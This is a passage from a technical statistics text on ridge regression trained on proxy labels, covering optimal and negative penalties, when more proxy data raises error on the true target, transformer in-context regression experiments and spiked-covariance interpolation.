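The penalty in the example minimizes the error on the proxy, according to the formula of Dobriban and Wager. The error curve is flat at its minimum, so a small change in $\lambda$ has almost no effect on this error. The alignment term is generally not flat there, so a small change in $\lambda$ in the right direction will lower the error on the true target.

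The direction of that change depends on how the alignment term responds to more shrinkage. Its rate of change with $\mu$ is

$$2\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\mu}\right)^2\beta_{P,j}\,\delta_j .$$

The best penalty for the true target is smaller than the best penalty for the proxy if this sum is positive for every $\mu$, and larger if it is negative for every $\mu$. When a proxy exaggerates some coefficients and understates others, the strong directions have more weight in the sum, and its sign can change with $\mu$.

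With $\Sigma = I$, setting the derivative of the whole formula to zero gives an equation for the best penalty:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\varphi\,\sigma^2}{\|\beta_P\|^2} \;-\; \frac{\beta_P^\top\delta}{\|\beta_P\|^2}\,(1+\mu)(1-d)^2 .$$

The first term is the optimum for the proxy, and the second corrects for the gap. Both $\mu$ and $d$ depend on $\lambda^*$, so one has to solve the equation numerically. The table lists the solutions for four true targets, with the same proxy, noise and aspect ratio as in the example.

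| True coefficients | Misalignment floor | Best λ for the true target | Excess risk at λ = 1 | Excess risk at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the proxy's | 0 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Length 1, cosine 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.52 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Half the proxy's | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.250 | 0.158 |
| Length 2, cosine 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 3.160 | 3.062 |

The improvement is modest in most of these cases. The relative improvement is largest when the proxy doubles every coefficient, because the whole gap then lies along $\beta_P$, the only direction in which a penalty can correct the fit. In the last row, the proxy understates the signal, so a smaller penalty is better, but label noise keeps the best penalty above zero.

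The effect does not disappear with unlimited data. As $\varphi$ goes to zero, the equation reduces to

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{\beta_P^\top\delta}{\beta_P^\top\beta_T}$$

whenever $\beta_P^\top\beta_T$ is positive. For the two unit vectors with cosine 0.8, the best penalty is 0.25. It shrinks the fit to $0.8\,\beta_P$ and lowers the excess risk to 0.36, whereas a vanishing penalty leaves it at the floor of 0.4. A model that deliberately underfits the proxy can therefore end up below the floor.

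### Negative penalties

When the true coefficients are larger than the proxy's, the best penalty can be negative. A negative $\lambda$ favours longer coefficient vectors and can make the coefficients larger than those that best fit the training labels. The ridge solution stays well behaved as long as $-\lambda$ is smaller than the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$. But when $\lambda$ is negative and there are more features than examples, the penalised objective has no minimum, because coefficients can grow without limit in directions that no training example covers. Patil and colleagues therefore define the fit through the matrix formula, which puts no weight on those directions.

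The best penalty can be negative even without a target gap. Kobak and colleagues reported this in 2020 with training and test data from the same source. They first used the activity of 3,116 genes in 64 rats to predict ten chemical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. They then simulated 64 examples whose features all tended to rise and fall together, with equal coefficients on every feature. The best penalty was negative when there were more than about 600 features. At 1,000 features it was $-150$ in their scaling, or about $-2.3$ in the scaling used here.

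The hidden penalty from weak directions explains this. In the simulation, nearly all the signal lies along one strong direction, and the many weak ones shrink the fit more than the noise justifies. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) likewise describes a negative penalty as a response to too much shrinkage. It also proposes running gradient descent on the negatively penalised objective and stopping after a finite time, which makes the stopping time a second setting to tune. In *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) showed theoretically that the best penalty is negative when there is no label noise, features outnumber examples and the signal is consistently larger along higher-variance directions. Patil and colleagues extended this to noisy labels and to signals that follow this pattern less closely, such as one split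 equally between the strongest and weakest directions.

All of those cases have $\varphi > 1$. Patil and colleagues prove that when $\varphi < 1$ (fewer features than examples) and the coefficients are the same in training and in use, the best penalty is never negative, even if the distribution of the features changes. A negative best penalty with $\varphi < 1$ therefore implies that the coefficients differ.

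Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which this happens. With $\varphi < 1$ and vanishing label noise, the best penalty is negative if

$$\beta_P^\top\,\Sigma^2(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-2}\,\delta > 0 \quad\text{for all } \mu \ge 0 .$$

This is the same sum that determined the direction of the correction above. For $\varphi > 1$, the theorem also requires the condition that would make the best penalty negative if there were no gap. In the simplest example, $\beta_T = 2\beta_P$, the gap equals $\beta_P$ and the expression is a sum of squares. Patil and colleagues plot this case at $\varphi = 0.5$ with correlated features and noise variance 0.01. The best penalty is positive for the proxy but negative for the true target, where it is close to the lowest value the theory permits.

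When the features are uncorrelated, $\beta_P$ has length 1, $\varphi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, the average fit equals $\beta_P$, so the alignment term is zero. The excess risk is 1.01, which is a floor of 1 plus a variance of 0.01. The best penalty, about $-0.065$, stretches the average fit to $1.19\,\beta_P$ and lowers the excess risk to 0.77. Stretching it further would bring $\lambda$ too close to the limit of $-0.086$, where the fit becomes unstable and the error grows without bound.

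Label noise pulls the other way. With $\Sigma = I$ and $\varphi < 1$, a slightly negative penalty beats no penalty only if

$$\beta_P^\top\delta > \frac{\varphi\,\sigma^2}{(1-\varphi)^2} .$$

In this example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.02. If the noise variance were 1, the right side would be 2, and the best penalty would be positive again, at about 0.075.

If we know that $\beta_T = 2\beta_P$, it is better to fit the proxy without a penalty and double the predictions, for an excess risk of only 0.04, than to use a negative penalty. The theorem is more useful as a warning about penalty searches. Most software considers only positive penalties, as Patil and colleagues point out, so a search may stop at zero even when a negative penalty would give a lower error.

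### Exaggerated labels when data are scarce

For the same training labels, if the proxy exaggerates the true target, the best penalty for predicting the true target is larger than the best penalty for predicting the proxy. But the best penalty when training on exaggerated labels can be smaller than when training on labels from the true target.

*Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2025) studies this second comparison. It considers models that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, as when loan applicants adapt to a scoring rule. In each round, the current model's coefficients, multiplied by a strength for each feature, shift the next round's training labels. The paper then tests the final model on the unshifted target. Positive strengths amplify the original signal in the labels, and negative strengths weaken it.

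With plentiful data and uncorrelated features of variance 1, a ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient in the same proportion, and the best penalty is approximately the average strength. If every feature has a strength of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 removes the error entirely. If the strengths differ, this uniform shrinkage leaves an error of roughly their variance. When the strengths are negative, the best penalty is also negative, even with unlimited data.

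When features outnumber examples, Cyffers and colleagues find that exaggerated labels still need a larger penalty than honest labels if there is little noise, but a smaller one if there is a lot. If features far outnumber examples, the switch happens when the noise variance is about half the squared length of the true coefficients.

Two opposing effects in the equation for $\lambda^*$ can produce such a reversal. Exaggeration increases the correction term, but it also makes $\beta_P$ longer, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise and reduces the first term. Suppose $\varphi = 1$, the true coefficients have length 1, and the labels exaggerate all of them by half. Exaggeration then raises the best penalty from 0.04 to about 0.19 when the noise variance is 0.04, but lowers it from 4 to about 3.4 when the noise variance is 4. In the noisier case, the best penalty is still larger than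 the proxy's own optimum of 1.8. At this noise level, the exaggerated labels also give a lower error on the true target, 0.72 compared with 0.83.

Cyffers and colleagues found the same reversal in data on 20,427 law students, where they predicted grades from 22 features and added the shift artificially. Stronger exaggeration raised both the best penalty and the error with 4,000 examples per round, but lowered both with 100.

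### An experiment with handwritten digits

Patil and colleagues also looked for negative optimal penalties in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a ridge regression on 64 images to predict the digit's numerical value from 1,000 random features. They then removed images of some digits from the test set and recorded which penalty gave the best predictions on the rest, averaging over 100 such training sets.

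With all ten digits in the test set, the best penalty was 1.03. It fell to 0.48 without the fours, to 0 without the threes and fours, and to $-0.48$ without the twos, threes and fours. Removing the ones as well raised it to 1.44. The paper suggests that the ones had contributed to the alignment that favoured a negative penalty.

The experiment is closer to covariate shift and does not test a proxy target, because an image of a seven has the label 7 in both training and testing and only the mix of images changes. The best linear approximation may also change, since a linear model that no longer has to fit the twos, threes and fours can use different coefficients for the rest. That would create something like a gap between $\beta_P$ and $\beta_T$, but the experiment does not separate this effect from the change in the mix of images. It does show that the best penalty can change sign on real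 images when the training data stay the same.

### More data with the right penalty

Patil and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that if the analyst always uses the penalty that is best for the true target, including negative values where necessary, the error on that target never rises as the sample grows and $\varphi$ falls. This holds for any target gap and any change in the feature distribution.

The four-part formula gives a short argument for this. Suppose the analyst collects more data and adjusts $\lambda$ so that $\mu$ stays the same. The alignment term and the floor then do not change. The quantity $d$ falls in proportion to $\varphi$, which lowers $v$ and therefore both the bias and the variance. Every fit possible with less data thus has a counterpart on the larger dataset with the same shrinkage and no more error, so the best penalty must do at least as well. Patil and colleagues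 prove the theorem in a related way, by showing that a ridge fit is equivalent to an average of many fits on smaller subsamples. A larger dataset still allows subsamples of every size that a smaller one did.

For the two unit vectors with cosine 0.8, the excess risk at the best penalty falls from 0.757 at $\varphi = 1$ to 0.628 at $\varphi = 0.5$ and approaches 0.36 with unlimited data. In the digit experiment, the error at the best penalty also fell steadily on all five test sets as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images.

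Adjusting the penalty is essential, and not only because of the target gap. With a fixed penalty, more data can increase even the error on the proxy. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, the variance rises with $\varphi$ up to $\varphi = 1+\lambda$ and then falls. A sample that grows from a third as many examples as features to half as many therefore has a higher variance at $\lambda = 1$, and if the labels are noisy enough, the total error goes up. (The statement of this result in the paper attributes the rise and fall to the bias, but its proof derives them for the variance.)

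The harder requirement is tuning the penalty on the true target. Patil and colleagues say that they study the ideal penalty, not how to find it from data. In practice, people usually try several penalties and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, as Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) note in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*. Their own method takes less computation. It estimates the coefficients and the noise from the training data and calculates the best penalty from those estimates. Both approaches find the best penalty for whatever the labels measure. With proxy labels, an analyst using either one would be aiming for $\lambda = 1$ in every row of the table above, although the best penalty for the true target ranges from 0.42 to 3.4.

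A held-out set with true labels would solve this, and it could be much smaller than a training set because it is used to choose only one number, the penalty. It might still have to be fairly large when the choice makes little difference, as in the second row of the table, where the right penalty lowers the excess risk by only 0.014. Analysts with no true labels have to tune on the proxy, and the theorem does not guarantee that more data will help them. If the gap is large enough, more proxy data makes the model worse at predicting the true target.

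## When more proxy data increases the true error

Nguyen and colleagues calculate how the error on the true target changes as an analyst adds proxy data, tuning the ridge penalty on the proxy at every sample size. This tuning removes double descent, so any rise in the error must come from the target gap.

More proxy data can increase the true error, as comparing no data with unlimited data shows. With no data, ridge regression sets every coefficient to zero, and its excess risk is $\|\beta_T\|_\Sigma^2$. With unlimited data, it learns the proxy exactly, and its excess risk is the misalignment floor, $\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2$. If the features have no bearing on the true target, so that $\beta_T = 0$, the excess risk is zero with no data but equals the misalignment floor with unlimited data.

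### A compact formula

Two numbers describe the gap when all features are uncorrelated and have variance 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{\|\beta_T\|}{\|\beta_P\|}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\beta_P^\top\beta_T}{\|\beta_P\|\,\|\beta_T\|} .$$

The first compares the lengths of the true and proxy coefficient vectors, and the second compares their directions. If the proxy and the true target are the same, both equal 1.

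The best penalty for the proxy is $\lambda = \varphi\sigma^2/\|\beta_P\|^2$. Let $s = 1/(1+\mu)$ be the fraction of each proxy coefficient that remains in the average fit. This fraction rises from 0 with no data to 1 with unlimited data. (With a subscript, $s_j$ is still the variance of a feature.)

In this notation, the bias relative to the proxy and the variance add up to

$$\frac{(1-s)^2\|\beta_P\|^2 + \varphi\sigma^2 s^2}{1-\varphi s^2} .$$

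At the chosen penalty, the equation for the effective ridge gives $\varphi\sigma^2 = \|\beta_P\|^2\,[\mu - \varphi(1-s)]$. Substituting this cancels the denominator, so the error on the proxy is $(1-s)\|\beta_P\|^2$, which agrees with a formula that Patil and colleagues derive for the case without a gap.

The target-alignment term is $2(1-s)(\kappa\cos\theta - 1)\|\beta_P\|^2$, and the floor is $(1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2)\|\beta_P\|^2$. Adding all three parts and dividing by $\|\beta_P\|^2$ gives

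$$\frac{\text{excess risk}}{\|\beta_P\|^2} = \kappa^2 + s\,(1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta) .$$

More data raises $s$ and changes nothing else. If $\kappa\cos\theta$ is above 1/2, the excess risk always falls as data increases. If it is below 1/2, the excess risk always rises, so the best sample size is zero. At exactly 1/2, the amount of data makes no difference. Nguyen and colleagues compare this switch to a phase transition in physics, because the lowest achievable risk has a kink at the threshold.

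Label noise does not move the threshold because it enters the formula only through $s$. With noisier labels, the model needs more data to reach a given $s$, but the noise doesn't affect whether a higher $s$ increases or decreases the true error.

### Why the threshold is one half

The product $\kappa\cos\theta$ equals $\beta_P^\top\beta_T/\|\beta_P\|^2$, the slope from regressing the true target on the proxy's noise-free part, $x^\top\beta_P$. A slope of 0.3 means that the true target rises by 0.3 units on average when this part of the proxy rises by one unit. More proxy data therefore helps only if the true target rises by at least half a unit on average for each one-unit rise in this part.

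The half comes from expanding the excess risk as $\|\beta_T\|^2 - 2\hat\beta^\top\beta_T + \|\hat\beta\|^2$. The middle term lowers the risk when predictions move with the true target, and the last term raises it when predictions vary. At the best penalty for the proxy, the middle term lowers the risk by $2s\kappa\cos\theta\,\|\beta_P\|^2$ and the last term raises it by $s\|\beta_P\|^2$. Both amounts are proportional to $s$, so the reduction is larger only if $\kappa\cos\theta$ is more than $1/2$. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (Song and Ding, 2026) uses a similar decomposition for forecasts of any kind. It also splits the last term into the size of the average forecast and the instability between repeated fits.

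The same factor of one half appears in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule for deciding whether to add a feature to a model trained on a proxy. Their rule compares leaving the feature out with fully learning its proxy coefficient, while the threshold here compares having no data with having unlimited data.

Nguyen and colleagues work through three kinds of gap:

- If the true coefficients are a shrunken copy of the proxy's, more data hurts when they are less than half as long.
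- If the two vectors have the same length but different directions, more data hurts when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees.
- If some features affect the true target exactly as they affect the proxy and the rest have no effect on it, more data hurts when the first group accounts for less than half of $\|\beta_P\|^2$.

Effects that reverse sign do harm sooner. If some coefficients have the opposite sign for the true target, $\cos\theta$ is 1 minus twice their share of $\|\beta_P\|^2$, so it falls to the threshold of $1/2$ when that share is only one quarter.

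### A cosine of 0.3

Let $\beta_P$ and $\beta_T$ both have length 1, so $\kappa = 1$, and let the noise variance be 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also 1. The table compares a cosine of 0.8, the value in the earlier examples, with a cosine of 0.3.

| Examples per feature (n/p) | s | Error on the proxy | Excess risk, cosine 0.8 | Excess risk, cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
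| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

In the last column, the cosine is 0.3, so the proxy's signal is positively correlated with the true target. But a model that learns the proxy perfectly has an excess risk 40 percent higher than a model that always predicts zero.

Cleaner proxy labels make this worse. With one example per feature and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, $s$ is about 0.73, and the excess risk at a cosine of 0.3 is 1.29 instead of 1.15. In this situation, labeling the proxy more carefully makes the model predict the true target less accurately, even though it predicts the proxy better.

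### When the features have different variances

Because ridge regression learns high-variance directions first, the error on the true target can switch between falling and rising as the sample grows. Nguyen and colleagues study a model in which half of the features have ten times the variance of the other half. Each half contributes equally to the proxy's signal, and they search numerically for the best penalty for the proxy at each sample size. They then introduce a gap between the proxy and the true target in one half at a time, by shrinking or rotating its coefficients.

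When the gap in the high-variance features is large enough, the excess risk peaks at an intermediate sample size, because the model learns the features that increase its error before the ones that reduce it. When the gap in the low-variance features is large, the risk falls at first and then rises, because these features have little influence until the sample is large.

A slightly different version is easy to calculate by hand. Let all proxy coefficients have the same size and random signs. Some features have variance 1, and ten times as many have variance 0.1, so each group again carries half of the signal. The compact formula then applies to each group separately, with its own learned fraction:

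$$h = \frac{1}{1+\mu} \;\text{ for the high-variance group}, \qquad \ell = \frac{0.1}{0.1+\mu} \;\text{ for the low-variance group}.$$

Suppose that the high-variance features have no effect on the true target, while the low-variance features affect it exactly as they affect the proxy. As a share of the proxy's total signal, the excess risk is

$$\tfrac12 h + \tfrac12(1-\ell) .$$

The excess risk starts at 0.5 with no data, peaks at about 0.76 and returns to 0.5 with unlimited data. If the noise variance equals the signal variance, the peak comes at about 0.86 examples per feature. If instead only the high-variance features affect the true target, the excess risk is $\tfrac12(1-h) + \tfrac12\ell$, which starts at 0.5, drops to about 0.24 at the same sample size and then rises back to 0.5.

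A small pilot study can therefore be misleading even if it measures the true target. In the first case, the true error would rise as the pilot added data, although it would fall with more data beyond the peak. In the second, the true error would fall during the pilot, but scaling up would undo the gain.

Song and Ding simulate a related problem in which the relation between features and outcome drifts over time. The true target is the current relation, so a longer history adds older examples whose coefficients differ more from the current ones. They fit ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 0.03 and measure $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as always predicting zero, and negative for worse ones. Extending the history from 16 to 256 examples lowered $R^2$ from 0.57 to −2.37 when the feature with the drifting coefficient had variance 1, but raised it from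 0.60 to 0.67 when that feature had variance 0.004.

This difference arises partly because an error in the coefficient of a low-variance feature has little effect on predictions. The penalty also limits how much of the outdated coefficient the model learns, to about 12 percent at variance 0.004, however long the history.

### Transformers that learn from examples in their input

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the theory on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer can learn a task from examples in its input, or context, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Earlier work had argued that transformers trained on linear regression problems make nearly the same predictions as a well-tuned ridge regression.

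Each problem had 32 features with variance 1. The researchers drew $2^{20}$ (about a million) sets of coefficients from a standard normal distribution and trained a small eight-layer transformer on examples generated from them, with noise variance 0.5. Each input was a series of feature vectors with their labels, followed by a new feature vector whose label the network had to predict. The number of labelled examples in the input corresponds to $n$.

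During training, the labels in the context and the answer to the final question followed the same coefficients. At test time, the labels followed $\beta_P$, but the correct answer followed $\beta_T$. The researchers used 10,000 new tasks, with contexts of up to about 48 examples. They first varied $\kappa$ while holding the direction fixed, then varied the cosine while holding the length fixed.

The errors agreed closely with the ridge formula. For small gaps, longer contexts lowered the error, and for large gaps they raised it. With so little noise, $s$ is roughly $n/p$ until there are as many examples as features, so most of the change takes place within the first 32 examples. At a cosine of zero, the theory predicts that the error nearly doubles over that range. (The stated noise variance implies a signal-to-noise ratio of about 64, but the paper gives 128 for these results. The difference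 would barely change the curves.)

Longer contexts are harmful here because the examples and the question follow different rules. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a theory of in-context regression in which both follow the same rule, and a longer context at test time can only lower the error. The transformer in the experiment was never trained on contexts with this mismatch, so nothing in its training taught it to discount the examples. A transformer trained on such contexts might learn to do so, but the experiment did not test this.

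A second experiment used the two-variance data, with a gap only in the high-variance features. The error of a transformer trained on equal-variance features peaked higher than the theory predicts for ridge regression. A transformer trained on two-variance data behaved like a ridge regression that penalises each coefficient in proportion to its feature's variance. This has the same effect as rescaling all features to equal variance, so the model learns both groups at the same rate.

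Equal learning rates can remove the peak. In the most severe case, the high-variance coefficients shrank to about 0.55 of their proxy values, and the others did not change. After rescaling, the two groups carry equal weight, so $\kappa\cos\theta$ is the average of 0.55 and 1, or about 0.77. This is above the threshold, and the formula predicts that the excess risk falls steadily from 0.65 to about 0.10 of the proxy's signal. The penalty's shape therefore matters as well as its size, even when the analyst tunes it on proxy labels alone.

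### Shuffled image components

Nguyen and colleagues also tested classification on MNIST digits and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, on 10,000 to 60,000 images. They then split the test images into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns ordered by variance, and shuffled the low-variance components between images. Shuffling preserved the components' overall distribution but removed their information about the label.

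Training on more images raised accuracy on the altered test set when most components were intact, but lowered it on both datasets when only a few were. This fits the prediction that the harm from a gap in low-variance features appears at large $n$.

The evidence is weaker than in the transformer experiment for two reasons. First, shuffling creates images with combinations of components that no training image had, so it changes the inputs as well as their relation to the labels. A proxy target need not change the inputs. Second, every model trained for 2,000 passes through its data in batches of 500, which means 40,000 updates with 10,000 images and 240,000 with 60,000. Longer training also lets a model learn weaker components, so some of the harm may come from the additional updates.

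### Why well-tuned ridge regression avoids the harm

Patil and colleagues proved that more data never increases the error on the true target if the analyst always uses the best penalty for that target. This is compatible with the result of Nguyen and colleagues, who use the best penalty for the proxy. As data accumulate, that penalty goes to zero, and the model loses the shrinkage that was limiting the error caused by the gap between the proxy and the true target.

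In the example with cosine 0.3 and one training example per feature, the best penalty for the proxy is 1, which gives an excess risk of 1.15 on the true target. The best penalty for the true target is about 7.2, which gives 0.97. With unlimited data, the best penalty for the proxy is zero and the excess risk rises to 1.40, while the best penalty for the true target is 2.33 and the excess risk falls to 0.91. An analyst who tunes on the true target never does worse than predicting zero, because they can always choose a penalty so large that the model ignores the data.

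A better tuning method does not help if its labels come from the proxy. In *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, Shinkyu (2026) proves that generalized cross-validation, a standard way to estimate prediction error without holding any data back, finds the best penalty among the candidates in large problems. This holds even if the candidates include zero and negative penalties and the linear model is slightly wrong. With proxy labels, the method finds the best penalty for predicting the proxy.

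A change in the feature distribution alone can cause less trouble. Patil and colleagues show that the best penalty doesn't depend on the new distribution if the coefficients are random with no preferred direction and are the same in training and use. The usual tuning methods then still work.

Rescaling the predictions is another way to avoid the harm. With equal-variance features, multiplying the proxy model's predictions by $\kappa\cos\theta$ changes the excess risk to

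$$\kappa^2\,(1 - s\cos^2\theta)\,\|\beta_P\|^2 ,$$

which never rises with more data. At a cosine of 0.3 it is 0.97 with one example per feature and 0.91 with unlimited data. The original predictions did harm because they were too large for the true target, and learning the proxy better made them larger still. Their correlation with the noise-free part of the true target is $\sqrt{s}\cos\theta$, which rises from 0.19 to 0.30 over the same range. A user who needs only the order of the predictions would therefore benefit from more proxy data even below the threshold, provided the cosine is positive.

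The theorem also assumes that new examples follow the same proxy rule as the old ones, which is often untrue of historical data. Song and Ding forecast the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios and tuned each model on the most recent data before the forecast period. Ridge regression had an $R^2$ of 0.352 with 16 months of history, 0.367 with 64 months and 0.360 with the full history. For the same three histories, the $R^2$ of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell from 0.355 to 0.337 and then 0.295.

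### What the error on the proxy can reveal

As with health costs, testing on proxy labels cannot reveal the gap. In the table above, the error on the proxy is the same for both cosines at every sample size. An analyst who sees only proxy labels can still learn how far along the path the model is, since the error on the proxy divided by the proxy's signal variance is $1-s$. The analyst can also detect a change in the proxy, because old models will then do worse on new proxy labels, and neither check depends on $\beta_T$.

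Monitoring the inputs during use does not help either. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that unlabelled images alone cannot reveal a change in the labelling rule, because the images look the same under both rules. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classification. With more unlabelled inputs, the analyst can estimate the input distribution more precisely, but cannot tell which labelling rule applies without assuming some link between the training data and the data in use.

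When the features have equal variance, an analyst can use a modest number of true labels to tell whether more proxy data will raise or lower the error on the true target. The analyst regresses the true outcomes on the proxy model's predictions, and the slope estimates $\kappa\cos\theta$ at any training sample size. More proxy data will lower the error if the slope is above 1/2 and raise it if the slope is below 1/2. The slope is also the best factor for rescaling the predictions, a result that Song and Ding derive for forecasts in general.

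The number of true labels needed depends on how noisy they are and how well the model predicts. In the case with cosine 0.3 and one training example per feature, if the true outcomes also have noise variance 1, it takes about 500 true labels to put the estimated slope two standard errors below 1/2. When the features have unequal variances, the slope changes as the model learns weaker directions, so the analyst has to repeat the check as the training set grows. In the hand-worked case where the high-variance features have no effect on the true target, the slope starts at about 0.09 and rises to 0.5.

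## Data with one dominant direction

In an extreme case of unequal variances, one direction has far more variance than any other. This happens when features share a common cause. For example, a student's marks in thirty subjects rise and fall together with general attainment, though each mark also varies on its own. Neural networks produce similar data during training. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Generalization for Least Squares Regression with Simple Spiked Covariances*, describe a result by Moniri and colleagues about two-layer networks. After one large training step on the first layer, its outputs are roughly the old outputs plus a few strong new directions that stand apart from the rest.

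In their later paper on risk phase transitions, Li and Sonthalia calculate the error of the minimum-norm interpolator on data with one dominant direction. They also let the labels depend on that direction differently in training and in use, so some of their theorems cover training on a proxy target.

### The spike and the bulk

Each feature vector is the sum $x = z + a$ of a *spike* $z$ and a *bulk* $a$. The spike is $z = \sqrt{\gamma}\,g\,u$, where $\gamma$ is the spike strength, $u$ is a fixed unit vector, and $g$ is a random number with variance 1, drawn separately for each example. The bulk is random variation of equal size in every direction, and we choose units in which its variance in each direction is 1. The features then have variance $1+\gamma$ along $u$ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to $u$.

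The training labels can respond to the two components differently:

$$y = \alpha_Z\, w^\top z + \alpha_A\, w^\top a + \varepsilon .$$

The vector $w$ has length 1 and sets the direction of the coefficients. The weight $\alpha_Z$ determines how strongly the label depends on the spike, and $\alpha_A$ does the same for the bulk. The true target has the same form and the same $w$, but its weights are $\tilde\alpha_Z$ and $\tilde\alpha_A$.

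The spike affects the labels only through $b = u^\top w$, the overlap between the target's direction and the spike. The target lies entirely along the spike when $b = 1$ and is orthogonal to it when $b = 0$. Li and Sonthalia call $b^2$ the alignment of the target with the spike, and call alignment beneficial if the error falls as $b^2$ rises. We use "overlap" to avoid confusion with the target-alignment term, which is unrelated to $b$ because it depends on the difference between two targets rather than on a single target.

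### Which settings involve a proxy

If all four weights are equal, this is ordinary linear regression. If $\alpha_Z$ and $\alpha_A$ differ, the target is not a linear function of the features, because the model receives only the sum $z + a$. But if the weights in use are the same as in training, the labels still measure the intended quantity, so there is no target gap.

A proxy problem arises when the weights in training differ from the weights in use. Li and Sonthalia call this case covariate shift, although in the relevant theorems the features have the same distribution in training and in use.

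To put the model into the terms of the basic identity, take the best linear approximation to each target. For the proxy it is

$$\beta_P = \alpha_A\, w + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,(\alpha_Z-\alpha_A)\,b\,u ,$$

and $\beta_T$ has the same form with the true weights. Write $D_Z = \tilde\alpha_Z - \alpha_Z$ for the error in the proxy's spike weight and $D_A = \tilde\alpha_A - \alpha_A$ for the error in its bulk weight. The misalignment floor is then

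$$\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac{b^2\,(\gamma D_Z + D_A)^2}{1+\gamma} + (1-b^2)\,D_A^2 .$$

The floor grows with $\gamma$ when the spike weight is wrong, but not when only the bulk weight is wrong. Suppose that $\gamma = 100$ and $b^2 = 1/2$. If the spike weight is off by 0.5, the floor is 12.4. If the bulk weight is off by 0.5 instead, the floor is 0.13.

### Li and Sonthalia's four parts

A fitted vector $\hat\beta$ makes one error on the spike and another on the bulk. Li and Sonthalia expand the second of these and obtain four parts, which they average over training samples:

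$$\underbrace{\gamma\,(\tilde\alpha_Z b - u^\top\hat\beta)^2}_{\text{"bias"}} + \underbrace{\|\hat\beta\|^2}_{\text{"variance"}} + \underbrace{\tilde\alpha_A^2}_{\text{"data noise"}} \;\underbrace{-\,2\,\tilde\alpha_A\, w^\top\hat\beta}_{\text{"target alignment"}} .$$

The last three add up to $\|\hat\beta - \tilde\alpha_A w\|^2$, the squared error on the bulk.

The names of these terms are easy to misread. The "variance" is the squared length of the fitted vector, so it includes the systematic part of the fit as well as the scatter between training samples. A model that has learned a linear target perfectly, with both weights equal to 1, has a "variance" of 1, "data noise" of 1 and "target alignment" of $-2$, which add up to an error of zero. The conference slides by Li and Sonthalia describe the data noise as irreducible error, but in this case the other two terms cancel it.

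Their "target alignment" also differs from the target-alignment term of the ridge formula because it does not contain the gap $\delta$. It is usually large and negative even when the proxy equals the true target.

To calculate the average of each part, Li and Sonthalia treat the spike as a small change to the matrix of bulk data. Meyer's 1973 formula gives the minimum-norm solution for the changed matrix. Each part then reduces to a combination of a few random numbers, which converge to fixed values as $n$ and $p$ grow.

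### When a strong spike increases the error

With no target gap and all weights equal to 1, their Theorem 1 gives the excess risk as $\sigma^2\varphi/(1-\varphi)$ for $\varphi < 1$. The spike makes no difference there, because unpenalised least squares does not shrink any coefficient on average. For $\varphi > 1$ the excess risk is

$$\left(1-\frac1\varphi\right)\left[1 + b^2\,\frac{\gamma\varphi^2 - 2\gamma\varphi - \gamma^2}{(\gamma+\varphi)^2}\right] + \frac{\sigma^2}{\varphi-1} .$$

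More overlap lowers the error if the fraction is negative, which requires $\gamma > \varphi(\varphi-2)$.

Suppose the spike strength equals the aspect ratio, $\gamma = \varphi$, and there is no label noise. With two features per example, the excess risk is 0.375 for a target along the spike and 0.5 for one orthogonal to it. With nine features per example, the order reverses, with excess risks of about 2.22 and 0.89 respectively. For the target along the spike, the four parts of the excess risk are as follows.

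| Part | φ = 2 | φ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Bias" | 0.125 | 1.78 |
| "Variance" | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| "Data noise" | 1 | 1 |
| "Target alignment" | −1.5 | −1.11 |
| Total | 0.375 | 2.22 |

The error along the spike causes the reversal. The same numbers follow from the ridge formula as the penalty goes to zero, and *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) also uses this approach for data with one spike. For $\varphi > 1$ the effective ridge is $\mu = \varphi - 1$, so the average fit keeps a fraction $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma+\varphi)$ of a coefficient along the spike and $1/\varphi$ in the bulk. At $\varphi = 9$ these are 56 percent and 11 percent. The interpolator learns the spike coefficient much better, but its remaining error there is multiplied by the spike's variance of 10.

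This also explains a sequence that Li and Sonthalia describe as surprising. For a target entirely along the spike, with no label noise, Theorem 1 simplifies to

$$\frac{\varphi(\varphi-1)(1+\gamma)}{(\gamma+\varphi)^2} .$$

The table shows what happens at $\varphi = 100$ as the spike gets stronger.

| Spike strength γ | Variance of the target | Excess risk | Share of variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
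| 1 | 2 | 1.94 | 97% |
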